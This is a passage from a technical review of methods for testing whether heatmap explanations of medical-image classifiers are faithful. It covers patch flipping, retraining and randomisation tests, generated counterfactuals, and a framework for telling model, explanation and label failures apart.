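The test score depends only on how the heatmap ranks the patches. A heatmap that gave B a value of 100 and left the other values unchanged would score the same as Single, although it would badly exaggerate B's importance. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest checking the size of the values as a next step. They also note that the tools they tested cannot show interactions between patches, such as when one patch matters only if another is present.

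### Sixty comparisons of slide-level heatmaps

The team's benchmark, published in March 2026, applied patch flipping to ten datasets. Four were for classification tasks, including detecting metastases and the virus HPV. Two were for predicting a number, such as a gene's activity, and four were for predicting survival. For each dataset, the team trained three types of MIL model on top of each of two encoders, for a total of 60 settings. The first type uses plain attention. The second is a transformer, in which patches influence one another before the model combines them. The third, Mamba, also lets patches interact but needs less computation on long lists of patches.

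The team compared six tools: attention, Single, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients, input times gradient, and the squared gradient. They ranked these tools and a random heatmap from 1 (best) to 7 on every slide.

| Tool | Average rank over all settings |
|---|---|
| Single | 1.8 |
| LRP | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 |
| Input times gradient, attention, squared gradient | 4.4 to 5.9 |

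Attention was much less faithful than the top three tools in almost every setting, and often little better than random. It came closer to them in classification.

The attention map's poor score may come partly from a mismatch with the test. Patches that lower the output can get as much attention as patches that raise it, and patch flipping penalises the map for mixing the two, even if the model depends on both. The penalty is fair when people read the map as evidence for the prediction, which is how papers usually present it. Someone who only wants to know where the model is sensitive would need a test that ignores whether the output rises or falls.

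The best tool depended mostly on the type of model and the task. Single came first for plain attention and Mamba, and LRP for transformers. This makes sense because a patch may have a different effect in a transformer when its neighbours are missing. Single would have been nearly useless on the misclassified HPV slide that Hense and colleagues examined, because the model gave almost the same output for each patch on its own.

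The benchmark doesn't require an accurate model. The models that predicted mutations in the gene TP53 ranked a random mutated tumour above a random unmutated one only 62% to 71% of the time, but patch flipping could still show which tool described them best.

### Different routes to an HPV prediction

After finding that LRP was the best tool for transformers, the team used it to study how one transformer recognises HPV in head and neck tumours. They took the 10% of patches with the highest scores on each HPV-positive slide and used software to count the types of cell in them. Grouping the slides by these counts produced four groups and one outlier.

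In the first group, 44% of the cells in the top patches were inflammatory cells inside the tumour, a known sign of HPV. In the second, many inflammatory cells lay outside the tumour, and every slide came from a tonsil. HPV-positive tumours often arise in the tonsils, so the model may have learned to recognise the site instead of the infection. In the third group, 74% of the cells were tumour cells. On five of this group's slides, a pathologist found no typical sign of HPV and some features typical of HPV-negative tumours. The team suggests that the model may have found a pattern that pathologists do not recognise. None of the measured features stood out in the fourth group.

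These groups are hypotheses about the model. The counts describe only the top patches, and if a slide is full of inflammatory cells, almost any selection of patches will contain many of those cells. Comparing the top patches with the rest of the same slide would help to distinguish what the model responds to from what is common in the tissue. The dataset also has only 42 positive cases, so some of the groups are probably small.

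### Slides with missing tissue

The main objection to perturbation tests is that removing part of an image produces an image unlike any in the model's training data, so the output may change because of the pixels that replace the removed part.

Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that this problem does not arise in MIL, because these models accept any number of patches and a removed patch does not need to be replaced. The remaining patches are a valid input, but they can still be unusual. Near the end of the test, the model receives 1% of the patches, all from one extreme of the ranking, and at the very end it receives a list of zeros. No training slide looks like that, so the early part of each curve is easier to trust.

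*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the same property of MIL to answer specific questions. Its method, HIPPO, removes chosen patches from a slide or adds real patches from another slide. The user can choose patches outlined by an expert or patches with high attention, or let the software search for those with the largest effect.

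Kaczmarzyk and colleagues applied HIPPO to models that detect breast cancer metastases in the Camelyon16 slides. The best model built on UNI, a pathology encoder, had classified the test slides perfectly. When the team removed all the tumour patches, its specificity was only 0.73, so it still reported cancer on about 27% of slides that should no longer have contained any. They conclude that some models rely on tissue outside the tumour. Others were surprisingly insensitive to small tumours, and neither fault is visible in an attention map or an accuracy figure.

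Incomplete outlines could also explain the 27%. The removal followed pathologists' outlines, and the Camelyon collection is known to have missing annotations. If an outline missed a few cancer cells, the model was right to report cancer. A pathologist could settle this by examining the patches that remained on those slides.

Removing a region tests whether it is necessary for a prediction, and keeping only that region tests whether it is sufficient. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* applied both tests to models that predict a gene-based risk score. The researchers removed every patch that touched the tumour in the first test and kept only the tumour in the second. They found that the tumour was both necessary and sufficient for a high-risk prediction, which fits the fact that the risk score comes from genes active in tumour cells.

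The first of these tests included only slides that the model had rated as high-risk. Some of those ratings will have been high partly by chance, so removing almost any large region might have lowered them. Removing equally large regions of other tissue would show how much of the drop in the ratings was specific to the tumour.

### Filling the hole with normal tissue

Many models take whole images rather than lists of patches, so a removed region has to be filled with something. In *IBO*, Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, on normal lymph-node tissue only. When a heatmap marks a region of a tumour image as important, the generator replaces that region with normal-looking tissue that blends into its surroundings. The team does this in four rounds, starting with the most important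 regions, and records the classifier's tumour probability after each round. They judge a heatmap to be better if the probability falls faster.

The team used another neural network to measure how different the filled images look from the originals, aiming to show that the generator's images are more natural. After the last round, the difference was 0.22 with the generator, 0.39 with blurring and 0.56 with black pixels. But redrawing the tumour exactly would score 0, the best possible result, so a low score can't show whether the tumour was replaced with realistic normal tissue or is still there. The tumour probability also stayed higher with the generated tissue than with a plain average colour. Either the plain colour did more than hide the tumour and disturbed the classifier in some other way, or the generator left traces of tumour behind.

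Afshar and colleagues then used the test to rank seven heatmap tools and compared this ranking with one based on overlap with the tumour outlines. Five tools had the same position in both rankings, compared with at most three for the other ways of filling the hole. This is weak support. Five of the seven overlaps were nearly identical, between 0.644 and 0.648, so the order of those tools may well be due to chance. All six fillings, even black pixels, agreed on the best and worst tools. More importantly, overlap with a pathologist's outline measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

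### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a different response, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, the gaps should no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. If its accuracy is still high, the deleted pixels can't have contained all the useful information. By this measure, many popular explanation tools did no better than choosing pixels at random.

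Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) that much of this result comes from how ROAR treats negative scores. Suppose a piece of fabric in a photograph raises a network's internal score for "kite" by 1 and its score for "parachute" by 2. If the two scores were equal before, the probability of "kite" falls from 50% to 27%, so a faithful tool gives the fabric a negative score for "kite". ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest scores first and leaves the fabric in place. The new network can then learn to recognise kites by their fabric, and ROAR counts its high accuracy as evidence against the faithful tool.

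Their remedy is to keep the highest-ranked pixels, delete the rest and measure how well a network performs on what remains. In tests on three sets of small images, all three tools scored worse than random under ROAR with 90% of the pixels deleted. When the team kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients consistently came first. They also replaced full retraining with a brief adjustment of the network's final layer. This is about 100 times faster, and the network stays closer to the original model because its earlier layers do not change.

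The retrained network in ROAR is a different network from the one being explained. ROAR therefore measures whether the deleted pixels contained information that some network could use, which is closer to the data ground truth than to the model ground truth. If two parts of an image are equally informative and the original model used only one, deleting that part will barely affect a new network, which can learn to use the other.

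Cai and colleagues judge their test partly by whether it ranks integrated gradients first, as they think theory predicts. This standard is risky because integrated gradients often failed the planted-signal tests. In their own experiments, its heatmaps were barely better than random on a transformer trained on the ImageNet photographs. They use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ to show what may have gone wrong. Both inputs affect the output, but they are always equal on the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, so the gradient there is always zero and integrated gradients assigns no importance to either. Adding noise to the points on the path greatly improved the tool's results.

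The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the answer. If a tool deletes exactly the pixels of a gland, a network can learn to recognise the gland's outline. Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) avoided ROAR for this reason in *Beyond Occlusion*, which looked for a faster way to explain a prostate cancer classifier. They used ROAD, a related test that is designed to leak less information and does not retrain the network.

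The existing tool, occlusion, covers one region at a time and records the change in output. Three faster tools related to Grad-CAM did better than occlusion in ROAD, the faithfulness test. Occlusion can score lower even though it measures the model's response directly, because ROAD removes many regions together, and their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

The three tools ranked differently when the team compared them with a pathologist's outlines. CAM, the simplest, was among the most faithful but matched the outlines less well than the other two. The team chose HiResCAM, partly because its maps resembled those from occlusion, which pathologists already found useful. HiResCAM also cut the time to explain all the slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours. However, the pathologist who reviewed the maps thought HiResCAM marked many more false positives than CAM. Its resemblance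 to occlusion is also a doubtful advantage, because occlusion was the less faithful tool.

### Randomising the model's weights

Other tests change the model instead of the image. A tool fails the sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues if its heatmap for an image looks much the same for a trained network as for one with random weights.

Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of images confounded this test. Adebayo and colleagues used photographs of single objects and handwritten digits on an empty background. A digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network will respond mainly to it. Heatmaps that highlight the digit may therefore be correct for both the trained and the random network, even though they look alike.

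In their causal account, the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses. The comparison should therefore cover several tasks $t$ to which the image $x$ could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\right]\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. If $\Lambda(x)$ is zero, the tool is insensitive to the model.

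Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. They tested the plain gradient, which had passed the original checks, and guided backpropagation, a variant that had failed them. Both methods now highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different heatmaps for the random network.

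This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but on ordinary digits its heatmaps for trained and random networks are still almost the same. The average over tasks is non-zero because of the artificial tasks, and a user with an ordinary task still gets a heatmap that reveals little about the training. The pair also compared the heatmaps by eye in a small number of examples.

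Passing the check is weak evidence that a tool explains the network well. A tool that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass, because new weights would produce new noise. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak for choosing between tools, since both tools they tested passed once the tasks were suitable.

### Generated counterfactuals

An image generator can change one feature of the tissue and leave the rest in place, instead of removing a whole region. *CPathOGen*, published in October 2026, describes a generator trained on 1.4 million image tiles from 1,114 breast cancer slides. The user supplies a map of where each type of cell should be and 16 numbers for the size, shape and colour of the nuclei. To make a pair of images, the user runs the generator twice from the same random noise, changing one of these settings between runs.

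Cell-detection software then checks whether the change appeared. In counts from three programs, two of which were not used to build the generator, the number of cells closely followed the request, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.95. Correlations for individual cell types were only 0.53 to 0.61. A request for more immune cells may therefore add cells that are not all recognisable as immune cells.

The paper uses the generated pairs to test classifiers, each built on a different encoder, that predict the molecular subtype of a breast cancer. It measures a classifier's response as half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If one subtype falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and another rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the response is 0.2. The paper divides the average response to four biological changes, such as larger nuclei, by the average response to two irrelevant changes, stain brightness and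 rotation.

| | ResNet50 | CTransPath | UNI2-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological changes (average) | 0.155 | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Stain brightness | 0.169 | 0.218 | 0.246 |
| Rotation | 0.120 | 0.085 | 0.109 |
| Published ratio | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| Ratio to stain brightness alone | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The published ratios are all above 1, which the paper takes as greater sensitivity to biology. But the last row, calculated from the same figures, shows that all three classifiers responded more to stain brightness than to the average biological change. The ratios exceed 1 only because rotation had a small effect. With UNI2-h, the most accurate of the three, changing the brightness changed the predicted subtype 35% of the time. The ratio also depends on how large each change is, and there is no natural way to decide how much brighter a stain must be to match a given enlargement of the nuclei.

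*SCALE*, from November 2026, searches for a tissue change that produces a desired prediction. It breaks down the numbers that the encoder UNI2-h assigns to patches into 12,288 sparse features. To make a slide look HPV-negative, for instance, the method finds the feature most closely associated with that class and shifts the most heavily weighted patches towards typical examples of it. A diffusion model draws the altered patches and blends them into their surroundings, and the classifier then processes the new slide.

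The method moved the classifiers' predictions in the intended direction in all nine kinds of edit, on 134 slides. The amount of editing needed varied widely. Changing about 6% of the tissue patches was enough to shift the prediction for a normal colon slide to near-certain tumour, while shifting a prediction from HPV-negative to positive required editing half of them. Even when the method edited every patch, the predicted probability of HPV reached only about 0.7. The classifier may depend on signs of HPV throughout the slide, or the edit may have changed the tumour cells without adding enough of the immune cells that often accompany the virus.

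Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases blind, with two judging each case. In 58 of 60 judgements, they considered SCALE's edited image closer to the target class than the original. In 55 of 60, they rated it more realistic than the results of two simpler methods. One of those methods left visible seams and the other often produced artefacts, so the comparison doesn't show that SCALE's images could pass for real tissue.

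According to the paper, if the prediction changes along with a recognisable change in the tissue, the model probably relies on that kind of tissue. If the prediction changes without a recognisable change in the tissue, the model may be using something irrelevant, such as the stain. If the tissue clearly changes and the prediction does not, the model may not be using what a pathologist would consider decisive.

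The first of these inferences is the weakest, because SCALE edits features from the same encoder that supplies the classifier's input. The generator learns to produce images with particular UNI2-h features, and it can do this partly through textures that no pathologist would notice. A reviewer can confirm that the tissue now looks like a tumour, but not that the visible change caused the prediction to change. These unnoticed textures would be less likely to affect the prediction if the edits were based on a different encoder from the classifier's.

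### Explaining one opaque model with another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, point out that when an image from any such generator changes a prediction, the reason may lie in the classifier, in what the generator has learned about typical images, or in faults in the generated image. One generator they tested turned very different brain scans into nearly identical ones. These images changed the classifier's prediction, but they revealed more about the generator than about how the classifier judged any particular scan.

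Their alternative uses no generator. For a brain scan classified as healthy, the method finds the most similar scan classified as diseased, then identifies a minimal set of pixels in the diseased scan that is enough for that classification. It takes a small rectangle in the healthy scan and shifts the brightness of its pixels, step by step, towards the values in that set until the classification changes. If this fails, it tries a larger rectangle. The better version of the method succeeded on 85% of brain scans within a fairly strict limit on how far the image could change, and on 67% of skin lesion photographs within a looser limit. The team has not tried it on tissue slides.

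These edits are easy to trace, but many would not look like disease to a doctor. Kelly and colleagues consider this acceptable because the aim is to find what changes the classifier's answer, and a meaningless edit that does so exposes a fault. But the original objection to perturbation still applies, because a scan with an oddly bright patch is unlike the training images, and the classifier might never make that mistake on a real scan. Realistic edits avoid this problem but depend on a generator. Innani and colleagues add that even realistic-looking edits can break biological rules, for example by giving nuclei impossible shapes, so an expert still has to check them.

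### When the model uses the wrong feature

Even a perfect faithfulness score would not show that the highlighted feature is related to the disease. For example, a heatmap that highlighted the grass would score very well for the classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them.

This could happen with the tonsil slides. If the model predicts HPV because it recognises tonsil tissue, removing that tissue will lower its output, and a heatmap that highlights the tonsil will be faithful. The prediction will usually be right too, because HPV is common in tonsil tumours. But the tissue would look much the same in a patient whose tonsil tumour had another cause. Testing whether the model detects the virus or only the tonsil would require tonsil tumours without HPV, and laboratory results to identify them.

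## Telling a failure of the model from a failure of the explanation

Suppose a network correctly reports cancer in a lymph-node slide, but its heatmap highlights a streak of marking ink instead of the tumour a pathologist outlined. The network may have used the ink, which would be a model failure. It may have used the tumour, in which case the heatmap is wrong and the failure is in the explanation. Or the ink may lie next to cancer cells that the pathologist overlooked, which would make the reference answer wrong and the failure one of labelling.

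These causes cover every mismatch. Let $E$ be the features that the explanation highlights, $M$ the features that the model uses, $D$ the features that truly bear on the label, and $R$ the features in the reference. If $E = M$, $M = D$ and $D = R$, then $E = R$. A mismatch between $E$ and $R$ therefore means that at least one of these holds:

$$E \neq M \ \text{(explanation)}, \qquad M \neq D \ \text{(model)}, \qquad D \neq R \ \text{(label)}$$

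Comparing $E$ with $R$ doesn't show which of these is true, and more than one may be. A difference between $M$ and $D$ can also be harmless, for instance if a sound model uses only one of two tumours on a slide.

In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) describes how it can be unclear whether the model or the explanation is at fault. In his example, LIME attributes a network's answer to the body of a bird, but the network still answers "bird" when the body is covered. He blames the network for answering confidently about a picture whose bird is hidden, although the usual conclusion would be that LIME was wrong. Blaming the network is fair if covering the body confused it, but if it had been recognising the background all along, LIME's explanation was wrong. He concludes that the problem disappears only for models simple enough that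 the right explanation can be read from them, and a hospital's network is not that simple.

### Scores against human outlines

Researchers often grade explanation tools by how well heatmaps match experts' outlines. Saporta and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in 2022 and concluded that heatmaps locate disease too poorly for people to rely on them. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023), Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues reply that such a score mostly measures the model.

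They trained a network, DenseNet-121, to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays. They then tuned it on 668 X-rays with radiologists' outlines, using a loss that rewards both correct classification and a particular heatmap:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \lVert H(x) - T(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $H(x)$ is the heatmap, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One version set the target $T(x)$ to 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, which pulled the heatmap towards the disease. The other reversed it, which pushed the heatmap away. The explanation tool was Grad-CAM throughout.

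| Finding | Tuning | Ranking accuracy | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | None | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central chest) | None | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Towards the outlines | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Away from the outlines | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Ranking accuracy is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it. The hit rate is the share of heatmaps whose brightest point falls inside the outline. Grad-CAM would have looked good in a benchmark that used the second network and poor in one that used the third, although the two networks had nearly the same ranking accuracy.

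The experiment shows that the score depends on the combination of model and tool, but not that the tuned networks used different parts of the X-ray. Grad-CAM colours positions in the network's last layer, and in DenseNet-121 each of these positions can respond to the whole image. Tuning could therefore have moved the evidence to other positions in that layer while the network still used the same pixels. If so, the low hit rate would be a failure of the explanation. Covering the outlined regions and measuring how far each network's output fell would have helped to show whether this happened, but the paper reports no such test.

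Tuning sometimes lowered accuracy too. In a larger experiment with three types of network and four tools, one DenseNet had a ranking accuracy of 0.76 when the team tuned it towards the outlines and 0.61 when they tuned it away from them. One of the transformers scored 0.72 both ways, even though the share of its heatmaps' credit inside the outlines differed by 17 percentage points.

Hit rates also differ between networks that nobody has tuned this way. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on the same X-rays and found them about equally accurate. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the outline 58% of the time for the DenseNet and 38% for the transformer, compared with 89% for the radiologists.

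For the transformer, the explanation tool is probably a large part of the problem. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM's correlations with them were only 0.08 to 0.22. Running several tools on the same model is an easy way to look for explanation failure, although tools that agree may share an error.

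### How much a mismatch reveals

How strongly a mismatch points to the model depends on how often the tool produces one when the model is sound. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are unsound, and that an unsound model produces a mismatch 90% of the time. If the tool also produces a mismatch for 30% of sound models, there will be 180 mismatches from unsound models and 240 from sound ones. The probability that a model with a mismatch is unsound is then

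$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{180}{420} = 0.43$$

Someone who rejected every model with a mismatch would reject more sound models than flawed ones. If positive controls show that the tool errs on only 5% of sound models, the same mismatch is much stronger evidence that the model is flawed.

| Situation | Mismatches from 200 unsound models | Mismatches from 800 sound models | Probability that a mismatch means an unsound model |
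|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errs on 30% of sound models | 180 | 240 | 0.43 |
| Tool errs on 5% | 180 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Tool errs on 5%, and 10% of references are wrong | 180 | 116 | 0.61 |

The last row assumes that errors in the tool and in the reference are independent and that either one causes a mismatch. A sound model then produces no mismatch with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$. A fairly small share of wrong references therefore cancels about half of the gain from the better tool.

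To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below 5%, we need at least 59 independent controls with no mistakes, since $0.95^n$ first falls below 0.05 at $n = 59$. The calculation of how likely a model is to be unsound after a mismatch also assumes that unsound models usually produce one. If they did so only 30% of the time, the same rate as sound models with the poorer tool, a mismatch would leave that probability unchanged at 0.2.

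### Four checks

Four checks can separate the causes, and the first two don't involve the explanation tool at all.

To recheck the label, a pathologist who hasn't seen the heatmap should read the lymph-node slide again, preferably with an additional stain. If this reveals cancer cells beside the ink, the mismatch between the heatmap and the label may disappear. If it confirms the original outline, that rules out a simple oversight, but the reference could still be incomplete, for example because it was drawn up before anyone knew that tumour cells near fat mattered.

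Label errors can easily be mistaken for model errors. Across ten findings, the DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues trained had a ranking accuracy of 0.83 at the American hospital that supplied its training data and 0.89 at two hospitals in Vietnam. Networks usually perform worse at new hospitals. The most likely reason this one did better is that the American labels came from automatic searches of written reports, while five radiologists had agreed on the Vietnamese labels. So some of the network's apparent errors at the American hospital were probably label errors, though the Vietnamese cases may also have been easier.

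Experimenters can test the model directly by adding ink to slides that have none and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues sorted their networks into dependent and normal ones this way. If almost no predictions change, ink of that kind can't be driving them, and the explanation tool is more likely to be at fault. If many change, the heatmap was highlighting something the network does use, although the network may also use the tumour.

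The count needs a baseline. *CPathOGen* reports that changing the brightness of the stain changed the predicted breast cancer subtype 35% to 39% of the time, depending on the encoder. Just rotating the image changed it 15% to 29% of the time, so some of these predictions were so close to the boundary between subtypes that almost any change to the image would have changed them.

Another direct test is to run the network on data from a hospital that doesn't use ink. If it still ranks patients well by risk there, it does not need the ink. If it ranks them badly, the missing ink may be the cause, but so may differences in patients, scanners or labels. A low detection rate alone doesn't show that the ranking is bad. At Stanford, the DenseNet's detection rate for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1% because the cut-off from the first hospital was wrong there, yet its ranking accuracy was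 still 0.83.

Experimenters should test the tool on a positive control, which is a network of the same architecture trained on similar slides arranged so that it has to use the ink. They also need a second network, trained on slides with just as much ink but no relation between the ink and the label. If the tool misses the ink in the first network, its failure to highlight ink in the model under study is no evidence that the model ignores ink. If the tool highlights ink in the second network, and that network's output does not depend on ink, then highlighted ink in the model under study is only weak evidence that the model uses it.

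A tool with a good record can still be wrong about one slide, so its faithfulness needs testing on that slide. Experimenters can remove the highlighted patches and compare the change in output with the change after removing equally many other patches. A larger change for the highlighted patches means that the network used something in them. If the output doesn't change, the tool was probably wrong, unless other patches carry the same cue. Keeping only the highlighted patches helps to test for that exception. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used such edits on brain tumours in which a model had missed a mutation in the gene IDH. The edits identified the regions responsible for the misses more reliably than attention did.

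The results are most informative in combination:

| Label confirmed | Adding ink changes predictions | Tool passes both controls | Removing highlighted patches changes the output | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Any | Label failure; repeat the comparison with the corrected label |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Model failure |
| Yes | No | No | No | Explanation failure |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably both, since the model responds to ink and the tool is unreliable |
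| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The model uses something else in those patches, perhaps a real sign that the reference omits |

### Testing an accepted explanation

Schirris and colleagues show that checking individual cases can overturn part of an explanation that seemed settled. They examined a published model that scores colorectal cancer slides for risk. Earlier analyses had concluded that the model gives high scores to aggressive tumour and to tumour growing into fat, and low scores to well-organised tissue with many immune cells. The team built a slide viewer that runs the model on any patch the user selects, then moved the patch step by step to include more of one feature.

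As the patch took in more fat mixed with tumour cells, the risk score rose from 6 to 11, as the explanation predicts. But the score also rose when the patch took in healthy glands, which should have lowered it. In one example, immune cells raised the score too, although in many other places they were associated with low scores. The gland result suggests that the accepted description of the model is incomplete, and that the model itself may be unsound, at least on slides with little tumour, because it gives healthy glands a higher risk score. Each move of the patch also dropped some tissue at the opposite edge, and the team picked the locations by hand, so the examples can refute a general claim but can't show how often it fails.

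The team also tried to grade explanations automatically. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, described each of 132 patches in words, then used an explanation to predict whether the risk model had scored the patch high or low. Its ranking accuracy was 0.62 with the detailed explanation, and the same with a crude rule that tumour raises the score and immune cells lower it. An irrelevant explanation about cows and camels gave 0.55, and reversing the crude rule gave 0.38. GPT-4o was therefore following the explanations, but the errors behind the 0.62 could come from either the explanation or GPT-4o's reading of the tissue.

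### Faults that heatmaps have exposed

The best evidence that heatmaps can diagnose a faulty pathology model comes from Hägele and colleagues, who studied three faults in training data.

The first dataset had 2,116 images of breast tissue, each labelled according to the cell at its centre. The heatmaps concentrated on the centre, and the network sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. In the second dataset, the team put a 5-by-5-pixel square, close in colour to the stain, in one corner of every cancer image. The network reached 100% accuracy on the test images, and its heatmaps pointed to the corner, although the square took up less than 0.1% of the image and was sometimes barely visible. For the third, the team left dead tissue out of the melanoma training images. The heatmaps then showed evidence for cancer in about half of the dead areas they examined.

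The team concludes that a heatmap of a single affected image can expose a fault that test accuracy hides. The case of the central cell also shows that a flaw in the labels can produce a flaw in the model. The heatmap was accurate, and the network had learned to match its labels, but those labels did not depend on most of each image.

Hägele and colleagues knew about all three faults beforehand, so they knew what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues tested users without this advantage and found that explanations exposed a shortcut mainly to people who already suspected one. Their measurements on hand X-rays suggest why. They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the planted hospital tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. Depending on the tool, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that depended on the tag and still 0.46 to 0.61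 for networks that ignored it. Guided backpropagation scored highest in both cases.

Participants rated how strongly they would recommend each model on a five-point scale. Those who saw heatmaps without a warning gave the sound model a median of 4 and the faulty one a median of 3, so they had some doubts about the faulty model but did not reject it. Participants with a warning and the concept-based tool gave the faulty model a 2. For users who suspect a visible shortcut, the team advises computing heatmaps on images that contain the shortcut, and for the class it accompanies.

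In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain more information than people can see. Using simple images of shapes, they trained 100 networks to depend on an artefact, such as a stripe, and 100 to ignore it. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% of the time with lists of the most influential training images. Heatmaps also helped the classifier on images without the artefact, if the images came from the class that the artefact usually accompanied.

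This is a real objection to the claim that explanations are useless for unknown shortcuts, but the classifier had an advantage that a hospital would not have. It had learned from 70 networks that depended on the same artefact, so the shortcut was unknown only to a human looking at the heatmap.

### Newer tests of the same question

Results in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) suggest that a highlighted artefact is even weaker evidence. The study revisited a famous success, in which a heatmap drew attention to a photographer's watermark that a network was using to recognise horses. Three groups of networks were trained to tell cats from dogs. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first group's training images, on half of each in the second group's, and on none in the third group's.

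The networks in the first group had learned the shortcut. Their ranking accuracy was 0.92 when the watermark was still associated with dogs and 0.79 when it wasn't. The heatmaps hardly reflected this. With all five tools, pixels under a watermark got roughly twice the average credit, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this credit, and whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

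Some of the credit that the tools gave the watermark in the other two groups may have been faithful. A network trained on many images with uninformative watermarks may have to use them as suppressor variables, and a watermark may disrupt the predictions of a network trained without any. But neither possibility explains why several tools gave the watermark less credit when the team reversed the colour code, giving dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones. The images still showed the same things, and the networks were about as accurate. Tools that multiply by a pixel's value tend to give low-valued pixels less credit, whatever the network has learned. By contrast, changing the test data exposed the shortcut clearly and needed no heatmap.

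Chapagai and colleagues asked whether heatmaps can at least warn of individual mistakes. This is a different question, since even a sound model makes mistakes, but many hospitals would use heatmaps this way. The study evaluated 303,768 decisions per network at the American training hospital, at Stanford and in Vietnam. For each finding a network reported, the researchers divided the share of the heatmap's credit inside the chest by the share of the image the chest covers. If 80% of the credit falls inside a chest that covers half the image, the result is 1.6.

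If heatmaps gave useful warnings, correct reports should score higher on the heatmap measure than false alarms. For the DenseNet, a random correct report scored higher than a random false alarm 48% of the time at the training hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Vietnam. The network's confidence did better at all three sites, at 61% to 69%. Adding the heatmap measure to a warning system based on confidence never helped noticeably. It made the system worse in Vietnam, because the system had learned at the training hospital to treat a concentrated heatmap as a weak sign of a false alarm.

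Their explanation is that a false alarm also needs evidence. In a DenseNet, the Grad-CAM map, before the tool discards negative values, adds up to the network's score apart from a constant. A confident false alarm therefore has strong evidence somewhere in the image, usually in the chest. The measure is coarse, because a network that relied on a chest tube would pass. A measure tied to the expected site of each disease might do better.

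### Why a tool can pass a control and fail on patients' tissue

The 5% figure in the calculation above is useful only if the error rate from the controls also holds for patients' slides. It might not, for several reasons.

Patch flipping may miss a shortcut because the signal is diffuse. Unlike a watermark, a darker stain covers the whole slide, and *SCALE* notes that relevant tissue changes can too. Suppose a network averages the values of a slide's patches, and a dark stain adds 0.5 to every patch and therefore to the slide's score. Removing any selection of patches leaves this 0.5 in place, because each remaining patch still has the stain. Patch flipping would not reveal the shortcut even if the heatmap were perfect, so the test has to change the whole slide. *CPathOGen* reports a similar result for changes to a single tile. In three survival models that average 16 tiles, changing the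 stain of one tile moved the predicted chance of surviving five years by less than one percentage point.

Mixed tissue causes another problem. Suppose a tool highlights 90% of the relevant cells or patches and 5% of the irrelevant ones. In a treated culture where 60% of the cells respond, 96% of what it highlights will be relevant. On a slide where only 2% of the patches contain tumour, the share falls to 27%:

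$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = 0.27$$

The tool works as well as before, but most of the patches it highlights are now irrelevant. In practice it may also work less well, because a slide contains many types of cell, some of them cut or overlapping, while a culture usually contains only one type.

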